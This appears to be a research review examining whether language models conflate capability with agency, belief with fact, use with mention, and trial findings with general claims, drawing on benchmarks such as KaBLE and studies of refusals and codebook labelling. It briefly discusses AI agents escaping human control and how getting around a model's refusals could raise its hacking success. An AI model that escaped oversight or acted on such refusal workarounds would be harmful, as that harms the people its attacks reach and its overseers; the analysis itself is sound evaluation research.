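These differences affect what counts as an error. The sentence "the new version is more intelligent, so it is more of an agent" is roughly true by definition for Bengio and colleagues, if nothing else about the system has changed, but for Chan and colleagues the conclusion doesn't follow. Anyone who marks such a sentence as a conflation therefore has to say which definition they are using. On all four accounts, however, the ability to carry out an attack doesn't imply that an attack will happen.

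### Two hard cases

The best candidate for a capable system with little agency is the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which nobody has yet built in full. It would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues count intelligence towards agency, but they would presumably say that even high intelligence is not enough to make Scientist AI an agent. Their own example of locked-in syndrome suggests this, since someone with that condition may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

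A harder problem, described by Bengio and colleagues, is that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. The model's capability hasn't changed, but the model and user together now pursue a goal. There may therefore be no answer to whether a model is an agent until someone specifies the system it is used in.

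The reverse case, high autonomy with modest capability, is more familiar. Feng and colleagues imagine a program that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large numbers of sums without supervision. They give it high autonomy and low agency. Chan and colleagues similarly describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would have to partly disagree, because they count running unattended as one of the things that make a system more agentic. They rate AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go and does nothing else, as more autonomous but less general than the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5.

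### From "can write exploits" to "will attack"

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Here is a constructed example of a model's report on a test:

> In tests, the system wrote working exploits for 60 of 100 known software flaws. It can therefore attack computer networks by itself. Once it goes online, it will attack hospitals and power stations, so the operator should keep it off the internet.

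The first sentence reports a capability. To get from there to the forecast, the passage needs at least four premises that it does not state:

- The skill carries over to real networks. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is only part of an attack, which also involves finding a target and getting past its defences. This is still a premise about capability.
- The system has the means, such as a network connection and permission to run code.
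- Nobody has to approve its actions. This is a premise about autonomy.
- The system tends to attack when it could do something else. The cause might be a goal it has picked up in training, a shortcut to finishing some other task, or an instruction from a user. This is a premise about propensity.

The argument leaves its first three premises unstated at "therefore" and its last at "will." Substituting each meaning of "able to attack," as in the clinic example, shows the problem. If the phrase means that the system can attack when told to, the test gives the claim some support, but the forecast doesn't follow. The forecast is more reasonable if the phrase means that the system is inclined to attack, but the test provides no evidence of that inclination.

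The operator could instead give the system 100 ordinary tasks in which breaking into another computer is one way to finish the job. The system might break in twice, or 40 times. Both results are compatible with the original figure of 60 exploits out of 100, so the operator can't use that figure to predict how often the system would break in during ordinary work.

The advice to stay offline could still be right. An operator who knows that a system can write exploits but doesn't know how it tends to behave has good reason to be careful, because the damage would be large if things went wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that the risk from AI agents grows with capability because an agent needs certain skills to escape human control, and those skills also increase the harm it could do afterwards. It is therefore sound to infer a higher risk from a system's ability to write exploits, but not to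 predict from that ability what the system will do.

### From "has no goals" to "can do no harm"

The opposite mistake is shorter, and probably more tempting to someone who has just noticed the first:

> The system only answers questions. It has no goals of its own, so it can do no harm.

The missing premise is that only a system with its own goals can do harm. This is false, partly because a person can supply the goal. Bengio and colleagues warn in their own proposal that someone might ask a Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon.

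A system can also do harm through a propensity that nobody would call a goal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It is capable of finding the best allocation, but a bias about age or gender leads it to treat people unfairly repeatedly. Simple errors can also cause harm. If the calculator program gets a tax rate wrong and runs unattended for a month, every invoice from that month is wrong, so its autonomy makes the damage worse.

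A system can also affect the world without acting on it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at 2 out of 5 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide, even though it could do nothing online or in the physical world without a person. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can do harm, so it is wrong to argue that a system is harmless because it has no goals.

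### Refusals that say "can't"

Research on refusals comes closest to measuring this conflation. A model asked how to get away with shoplifting may reply "I can't help with that". It could write the tips, so the reply describes a refusal as an inability.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals by the reason behind them, using 16 categories in two main groups. The "cannot" group covers requests that a model is unable to meet, for example because it can't produce images, lacks a skill, or doesn't have the information. The "should not" group covers requests that it ought to turn down, for reasons such as the law, privacy, copyright or dangerous content. The researchers collected 8,650 examples from public datasets, more than half of them from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o proposed a label for each and one person checked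 it. Four people then labelled 501 of the examples independently.

The four annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each annotator's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61. All four chose the same category in only 27 percent of cases. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary refusals would probably be higher.

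Classifiers did about as well as this would suggest:

| Classifier | Agreed with the majority of annotators |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | 52.5% |
| Mistral Large | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% |
| BERT, a small language model | 37.0% |
| Random guessing | 6–8% |

The winning classifier's main advantage was its price. Trained on artificial refusals, it cost about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o.

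These scores are weak evidence of whether a program can tell "cannot" from "should not". They cover all the categories, and most of the mix-ups the researchers describe are between categories in the same group, such as legal compliance and intellectual property. Separating the two groups may be much easier.

A more basic problem with using the results as evidence of conflation is that the labels record why a model refused, regardless of its wording. Many refusals gave no reason, so the annotators inferred one from the request. If the request was about shoplifting, they would label "I can't help with that" as "should not" because they know that shoplifting is illegal. The distinction comes from the annotators, since the reply alone could belong to either group.

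Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied the reasons models state for refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, they sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses. On a sample of 77 refusals, GPT-5.5 and human coders agreed on the reason 94 percent of the time. The models refused 77 percent of the requests. Of these refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, such as that the act would hurt someone, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the model's rules, and 1 percent cited an inability.

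When language models refuse a harmful request, the reason they give is almost never a lack of skill. This makes it likely that "I can't" is usually an idiom. People use it the same way when they say they can't discuss a colleague's salary, even though they are able to.

The 1 percent may be slightly too low. Li and colleagues told coders to disregard phrases like "as an AI", so they counted "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" as giving no reason, although some readers would take it as a statement about what AI systems are able to do. The study also used only harmful requests, where ethical reasons are most likely, so it doesn't show what reasons appear in refusals of requests that are merely difficult.

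### When a test confuses the two

A refusal worded as "I can't" can be mistaken for inability. That mistake doesn't harm a user who wanted shoplifting tips, but it may seriously mislead an evaluator who is trying to find out what a model can do.

A capability score that counts refusals as failures also measures the model's willingness. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 hacking tasks, and the model refuses 40, attempts 60 and completes 45. Its score is 45 percent, but it completed 75 percent of the tasks it attempted. If it would do equally well on the tasks it refused, someone who got around its refusals could use it to complete 75 of the 100.

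Tests of propensity can make the opposite mistake. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, they often confuse propensity with capability, or with a model's refusal mechanisms, when their scenarios vary in difficulty. For example, a test might give a model 100 opportunities to attack another computer and count only successful attacks. If the model tries 30 times and succeeds 6 times, its score of 6 percent makes it look fairly safe, though it tried to attack in 30 percent of cases. If a later version tries just as often but succeeds 27 times, its score rises to 27 percent, and the developer might mistake greater competence for greater aggression.

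A language model that summarises either test will probably repeat the evaluator's mistake. A reader who compares the summary with the published report would find no discrepancy, because the conflation is already in the report.

### Researchers merge the terms too

A model that conflates these concepts may only be reproducing how people write about AI. The literature on agency gives this explanation plenty of support. Feng and colleagues note that earlier work used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list autonomy as one of four components of agency, but in their section on autonomy they describe agency itself as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is what they mean by autonomy elsewhere.

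Research on refusals has similar slips. Von Recum and colleagues set out to separate "cannot" from "should not", but they define a refusal on legal grounds as one due to the model "not being able to carry out the instruction" because it would be illegal. Their example of a request that belongs to both groups is one for a video of the digits of pi, with far more digits than any computer could calculate, but both obstacles they identify are "cannot" reasons. Li and colleagues include a model's claim to lack agency, emotions or personhood in their category for lack of capability, so "I don't have personal desires" falls under the same heading as "I don't have enough information".

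Some of these slips are harmless. The definition of legal compliance doesn't affect the refusal statistics, since annotators evidently understood the term. Other slips could produce misleading counts, because anyone who used Li and colleagues' category to measure how often models deny being able to do something would also count denials of having wants.

When a model uses "agency" and "autonomy" as synonyms, this is poor evidence that it lacks the distinction, because well-informed people do the same. The reply does not excuse the exploit passage, though, whose conclusion does not follow no matter how many people argue that way. The reply is also only a hypothesis about where the wording comes from, and nobody seems to have tested it for these terms.

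### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure how often model-written text contains an inference from capability to agency, or from a lack of goals to a lack of danger. Refusals are a poor substitute for such a measurement because their wording is mostly idiomatic. The claim that models make these errors in their reasoning currently rests on examples, which are easy to construct.

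The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write fact sheets about invented AI systems, so that a model could not fall back on what it had read about real ones. Each sheet would give three facts and vary them independently:

| Fact | Versions |
|---|---|
| Success when told to attack | 10% or 90% |
| Attempted attacks during ordinary tasks | 0 of 200, 60 of 200, or not tested |
| Human approval of each action | Required or not required |

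That makes 12 versions. For each, the model would answer a direct question about whether the system is likely to attempt attacks and, in a separate session, write a short risk summary for a manager. Both prompts would contain the same facts, unlike most of the pairs in Okumura's study of business advice. People who did not know who wrote the text or which version it was based on would then mark every forecast. They would need fixed definitions because the experts disagree so much.

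A writer who keeps capability and agency apart should change the forecast when the number of attempted attacks changes, and should say the answer is unknown if nobody has tested for attempts. A flat "it will attack" based only on the 90 percent would be the sign of conflation. The forecasts have to be about attempts because a more skilled system would complete more attacks even if it attempted no more of them. Since 60 attempts in 200 would justify a warning, a model that called every forecast premature would be wrong on a third of the sheets.

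A few extra sheets could test for the opposite error by describing a system that pursues no goals but gives detailed answers to people who plan to do harm.

Human writers should get the same sheets as the models. If they inferred agency from capability as often as the models did, the models' errors would not be evidence of a problem peculiar to machines, although either text would equally mislead an operator who relied on it. If the models did so far more often, common usage could not fully explain their errors.

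## Which other distinctions do models lose?

Researchers have tested language models more directly on three other distinctions: what someone believes versus what is true, using a word versus mentioning it, and a finding about a sample versus a general claim.

### Belief and fact

Suppose a patient tells a clinic's intake assistant, "I believe my tablets are for pain", but the prescription shows that they are for blood pressure. Unless the patient is lying or joking, they do hold this belief, even though it is false. The doctor needs to know both what the tablets are for and what the patient believes, because someone who thinks a tablet is for pain may stop taking it when nothing hurts. If the record gives only the correct purpose of the tablets, the doctor can't learn of that risk from it.

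The main test of this distinction is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues reported results for 15 models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and for 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025). One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The claim p is false in half of the questions, but the right answer is always yes.

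GPT-4o answered 98.2 percent of these questions correctly when p was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. According to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for older models.

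The newer models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. On questions about what Mary believes, their accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower when the belief was false. They also judged about 91 percent of plain factual claims correctly, whether the claims were true or false. A model that could not tell belief from truth should have failed on Mary's beliefs too, so the newer models probably can tell them apart but often fail to do so when the belief is the user's.

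### Is the model just being helpful?

One explanation is that correcting a user's false belief can help the user, but Mary isn't there to hear a correction. On this view, a model that corrects the user is being helpful, not confused.

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who co-led the KaBLE research, gives an example that partly supports this. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe is in use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it contains nothing false and some users would welcome it.

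The defence is weaker for the benchmark, where a model that picks "no" makes a false statement about the user. It could have picked "yes" and then pointed out that the claim is wrong. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, recommends acknowledging the belief before correcting it in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*.

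Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested the explanation by adding an instruction to the KaBLE question that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. They used ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. The table gives average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

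| Instruction about fact-checking | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Required | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Permitted | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 94.5% | 80.7% |

Forbidding fact-checking cut the gap between true and false claims from 38 points to 14. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report beliefs but confuse the task with checking facts. The models' written reasoning fits this account. In a sample of 9,000 answers, 43 percent relied on checking the claim. When the claim was false, 25 percent of the answers that relied on checking were right, compared with 76 percent of the others.

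In one of these answers, Gemma 3 12B stated that the question was whether a claim about the First Crusade was true. It found two errors in the claim and answered no. The answer is a conflation because it reports the result of this fact-check as if it were a fact about the user. This holds even if the model can avoid the conflation under other instructions.

The pattern reversed for the phrase "I seriously doubt that p", which is further evidence. Without an added instruction, the models were right 54 percent of the time when p was true and 69 percent when p was false. This is the pattern to expect if the models were often judging whether the doubt was justified instead of whether the user had it.

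The right answer in this experiment is always yes, so an instruction that simply made the models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim ruled out a preference for the first option by moving "yes" around the list, but they didn't rule out a preference for the word itself. They suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" The instruction against fact-checking also includes the phrase "the user's stated belief", which points the model to the distinction, much as Okumura's request to reconsider mentioned causation.

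Newer models were not reliably better. With the verb "believe" and no added instruction, Qwen 3.5 27B answered correctly for 85 percent of false beliefs, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did so for only 33 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 93 percent. All three scored at least 96 percent when the prompt forbade fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so their results do not show how the leading commercial systems of 2026 would perform.

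A model could also merge belief and fact in the other direction, by taking someone's belief as proof. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 open models of up to 30 billion parameters false statements in 19 styles, then asking about the facts. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive styles, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive. Reported beliefs therefore persuaded the models less than most other wordings did, though this comparison doesn't show that they had no effect.

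### Use and mention

"Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. People also mention words when they quote somebody else, which they can do without agreeing. Online, the distinction matters most for counterspeech, in which someone repeats a hateful or false claim to rebut it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on pairs of posts. In one pair, a post calls a COVID vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and a reply repeats the phrase to explain why it is wrong. One task was to classify each text as using or mentioning the harmful language. Another was to detect whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation.

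| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a rebuttal of hate speech for use | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Took a rebuttal of misinformation for use | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Took misinformation for mention | 49.8% | 3.9% |
| Flagged a rebuttal of hate speech as hate speech | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Flagged a rebuttal of misinformation as misinformation | 22.1% | 10.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified few rebuttals as use, but only because it tended to answer "mention", which it also did for half of the real misinformation. GPT-4 tended to answer "use" and made fewer errors overall. A website that removed everything GPT-4 flagged as misinformation would still have lost about one in ten of the replies correcting misinformation.

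Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing use and mention causes these wrongful flags. GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the rebuttals it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5 percent of those it had correctly identified as mentions. This is consistent with their argument, but a rebuttal that is hard to understand could also cause both errors.

In the same figures, GPT-4 mistook some rebuttals for use but still correctly judged 84 percent of those to be harmless. A question about "use" and "mention" can therefore make a model look more confused than its other answers suggest. Mancoridis and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which models defined a concept correctly but then failed to apply it.

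Explaining the distinction in the prompt significantly reduced the errors, which also suggests that the models could draw it with help. But these models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

A more recent experiment tests a related distinction, between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is an odd thing to assert, although both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The oddness disappears if a pupil reads the first half from a worksheet, as her teacher asked, and then adds the second half as her own comment, because she has not asserted that the gate is closed.

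Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether what Robin said made sense in each situation. With reasoning on, the models answered yes 53 percentage points more often on average when she was reading aloud. The classroom setting by itself explains little of this difference. It raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by 6 points and slightly lowered acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin had not read out the first half. For most of the models, the answer therefore depended on whether Robin was speaking for herself.

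How they did so is less clear. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, so they may have been recalling a textbook example. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say if their evidence supported a claim but they believed the opposite. In their answers, the models only denied the claim. But when asked who might say a sentence like Robin's, they included people in that position. A model that understood the sentence by imagining what a speaker would say should have given matching answers.

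Nobody in that experiment rebuts a harmful claim, so it doesn't show how often a current model would wrongly flag counterspeech. But its results make it unlikely that current models treat every sentence as the speaker's own opinion.

### A sample and a general claim

"Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" reports what happened to the people in a trial, while "The drug prevents strokes" is a claim about patients in general, including those who are older or sicker than anyone in the trial. A good trial can support the wider claim, but a summary that replaces the first sentence with the second may leave out the reasons for caution.

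Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of these features:

- It was a generic, which describes a whole category in the present tense without saying how many or which members it applies to. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
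- It gave a result in the present tense. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommended an action, such as offering a therapy, where the source might only have reported that patients benefited from it.

Two people coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and agreed closely with the first two (scores from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

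Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts did, depending on whether the prompt simply asked for a summary, told the model to work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
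| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. These figures are the number of summaries that overgeneralised minus the 20 original abstracts that also did. DeepSeek overgeneralised in 46 summaries after a simple request, which gives the 26, and LLaMA did so in 93 after a request for accuracy, which gives the 73.

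Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table that received all three prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people finding it harder not to think of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they have not tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, seemed to help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

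Some of the paper's comparisons exaggerate the problem because they treat odds as probabilities. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. But 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained one, and 89 of the 100 summaries did when the model was given the simple request, which is about 4.5 times as many.

The 39 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds of 89 to 11 are about 32 times odds of 20 to 80, and the study's statistical model, which also accounts for other factors, gives 39. The calculation is legitimate, but the sentence reporting it conflates two quantities.

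### How much of it is grammar?

The scoring also depends heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so every generic also has the second feature. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for their older models by type of change, across eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that overgeneralised where the abstract had not equals the number that changed a past-tense result to the present. For those models at least, the overall score in effect counted changes in tense.

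Tense partly reflects the habits of a field. Medical journals often prefer the past tense for results. The study's other 100 abstracts came from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the published totals imply that 88 of them already had generalised conclusions, over four times the rate in the medical abstracts. This is probably because many scientists in those fields describe their results in the present tense, not because they are less careful. A model that uses the present tense for a medical trial may be following a different convention from medicine's.

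Some changes make little difference. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower rate of obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept the reference to adults with obesity. A doctor would probably act the same way on either sentence, so this looks like the harmless loose wording described earlier.

Summaries can also change details that could affect treatment. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn the dose or how long the trial lasted. The summary also calls the drug safe, though the abstract's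 conclusion was about blood sugar.

The best evidence that the models' wording isn't just normal for summaries is a comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 medical articles did not generalise significantly more often than the articles did. For the same articles, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, and press officers might generalise more than the experts did.

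Several of the models clearly made broader claims than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified, so it is uncertain how often those claims misled anyone. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Where the errors become visible

LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide looks sound on its own and may be true. A reader who has the abstract can see that the sentence omits the doses and the 26-week limit, but would need the results of other trials to judge whether the wider claim is justified. If the summary had given these details before calling the drug effective and safe in general, the generalization would have been visible in the text, as it is in the clinic passage about positive tests.

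Detecting an error about belief usually requires less outside information. A reader needs only the question, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to see that the answer "no" is wrong. Sometimes the model's written reasoning also exposes the mistake, as it did in the answer about the First Crusade. The clinic's intake record is harder to check because "The patient takes tablets for blood pressure" is accurate, and a reader would need the conversation to see that the record leaves out what the patient believes.

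A reader can't find an error about use and mention without reading the original post and understanding whether its writer was making a claim or only mentioning it. A summary that attributes the gene therapy claim to the person who rebutted it would still read well. Comparing the summary's wording with the post's might not help, because a rebuttal often repeats the claim it rejects, sometimes without quotation marks.

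News coverage of KaBLE contains a similar mistake. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reported that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". In fact, they tended to correct the belief when they should have acknowledged it. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, and it describes a failure that many readers would expect from a chatbot. The publisher's press release, further down the same page, reports the finding correctly.

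## Do models follow a stated definition or the familiar meaning of a word?

Anyone who counts protests in news reports first has to decide what a protest is. The everyday meaning of the word doesn't settle whether a strike, one person with a placard, or a crowd that breaks windows qualifies. Political scientists therefore write codebooks, documents that define each category and explain how to apply it. These stipulated definitions fix what a word will mean in one project, and can depart from ordinary usage without being wrong.

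Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks:

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Violence by protesters | Yes | No | Yes, as a riot | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | Yes | Not recorded |
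| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

ACLED, a dataset on political violence and protest, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by three or more people who do not use violence themselves. Suppose a model receives this definition and 1,000 news reports. In 300 reports people demonstrate peacefully, in 100 demonstrators attack shops or police, and the other 600 are unrelated to protest. A model that ignores the definition and uses the everyday meaning will label 400 reports as protests.

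That model labels about 900 of the 1,000 reports correctly, yet its count of protests is a third too high. It labels all 300 peaceful demonstrations correctly while applying a neighbouring concept, so the error shows only in the 100 violent cases, and a test set with few of them would miss it. The model had the definition, so the error wasn't caused by leaving it out of the prompt.

### Changing the codebook to see what the model uses

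Ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether a model follows a category's definition or its name, because both usually lead to the same label. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, therefore altered the codebook and checked whether the labels changed as they should. They tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, on reports of political violence in Pakistan, using 12 categories such as riot and assassination. With the unaltered codebook, the models had F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.57, weighted by category size. Both were good at giving the correct label when shown its definition word for word.

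In one test, the researchers replaced every category name with an uninformative one, such as "LABEL_1", and kept the definitions. A model that used only the definitions would have done just as well, but both models did worse, so they had relied partly on the names. They may still have used the definitions, with familiar names making the categories easier to keep track of in a 1,600-word codebook.

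The researchers also kept the real names but shuffled them, so that each one stood above another category's definition. If the definition of a riot appears under "assassination", the right label for a riot is "assassination". The scores fell again. This test is harder than the one with neutral names, because a model that relies on the familiar meaning of a name is now misled by it, whereas a neutral name just gives it no help.

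In a further test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the report. They tried all four combinations of original and altered codebook with original and altered report. To pass, the model had to get all four right, withdrawing its label only when both were altered. The rule is absurd, but like ACLED's exclusion of violent protesters, it rules out a label that would otherwise fit.

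Both models did poorly, which Halterman and Keith take as evidence that the models were not following the codebook's specific definitions. But the scoring exaggerates the failure. Mistral-7B labelled only 49 percent of the reports correctly with the normal codebook, so it would have failed on about half of them even if it had applied the elephant rule perfectly.

Mistral-7B also overlooked real exclusions. In party manifestos, it labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare "or" education, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. In protest reports from the United States, it chose "rally" for an event that met the definition of a demonstration, apparently because that word appeared in the first sentence. With the Pakistan codebook, the model scored higher when given only the category names than when given the names and short definitions,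 though it scored highest with the full codebook.

### Definitions against names and labelled examples

Fine-tuning on human-labelled reports raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to follow the codebook. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the same three collections of texts.

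They moved every definition to a different label, as in the shuffling test, but recorded which way each answer went. An answer could match the reassigned definition, keep the original label, or do neither. They repeated this with ten different rearrangements and 1,000 texts from each collection. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B's answers were:

| Texts | Matched the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Another label | No valid label |
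|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5 percent of the time for US protests (eight labels), 8 percent for Pakistan (12 labels) and 2 percent for manifestos (49 labels), and the model did hardly better. If it had ignored the definitions, it would have kept the original label for about half of the Pakistan reports, which is how often it got them right with the normal codebook. It did so for only a fifth, so the rearranged definitions did change its answers, but rarely to the reassigned label.

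A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on two of the three collections in a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement. It matched the reassigned definition 24.5 percent of the time for both US protests and Pakistan, but never for manifestos. In all three collections, it kept the original label at least about twice as often as it matched the reassigned definition.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each collection. In all six cases, accuracy with the normal codebook improved, and the share of original labels under the rearranged codebooks rose by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share of answers that matched the reassigned definitions fell in two cases, rose by 2 points in one, and did not clearly change in the other three. The models had become better at reproducing the old labels without becoming more responsive to the definitions, which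 the accuracy figures alone would not show. This is not very surprising, since every training example used the original labels and nothing rewarded a model for responding to a changed definition.

Labelled examples in the prompt also raised accuracy. For each Pakistan report, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 20 most similar reports from the training data and showed them to the model with their human labels. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774. Without a language model, a program that picked the most common label among the same 20 examples scored 0.760. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels of similar reports and required no understanding of the categories.

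To see what happens when examples and definitions disagree, the researchers swapped two labels in each collection: "protest" and "rally" in the US data, and "assassination" and "terrorism" in the Pakistan data. The first three columns of scores below count an answer as right if it fits the swapped definitions:

| Model and texts | Swapped definitions, no examples | Swapped definitions, examples with old labels | Swapped definitions, examples relabelled to match | Normal definitions and examples |
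|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US protests | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Pakistan | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |

About half of the Pakistan reports belong to the two swapped categories, so a model that ignored the swap could hardly have scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.562 without examples, so it must have followed the swapped definitions some of the time. Adding examples with the old labels lowered its score to 0.392. Relabelling the same examples to match the swapped definitions raised it to 0.793, almost as high as when nothing was swapped.

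Labelled examples thus had the most influence, but the familiar names also mattered. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral codes and kept the conflict between definitions and examples, Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.221 to 0.480 on US protests, but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on the Pakistan reports. The everyday meanings of "protest" and "rally" seem to have caused much of the difficulty with the US data.

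Correct definitions did not reliably stop the models from following wrong examples either. Given the normal codebook and examples with swapped labels, Llama-3.3-70B switched 79 percent of the Pakistan reports it had put in one of the two categories to the other. For US protests, it switched 20 percent, compared with 69 percent when it had only the examples. A research team that revises its definition of "protest" but reuses its old labelled examples could easily keep measuring the old concept.

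These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about ordinary research. First, the models are open ones from 2023 and 2024, far behind the best systems of 2026. Second, a codebook that defines terrorism under the heading "assassination" looks like it contains a typing error, so keeping the usual labels may be a sensible response. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their audit tests whether a model follows a new pairing of labels and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary. ACLED's rule about violence is a boundary, and a model might follow it even if it would not label a murder a riot when a codebook requires it.

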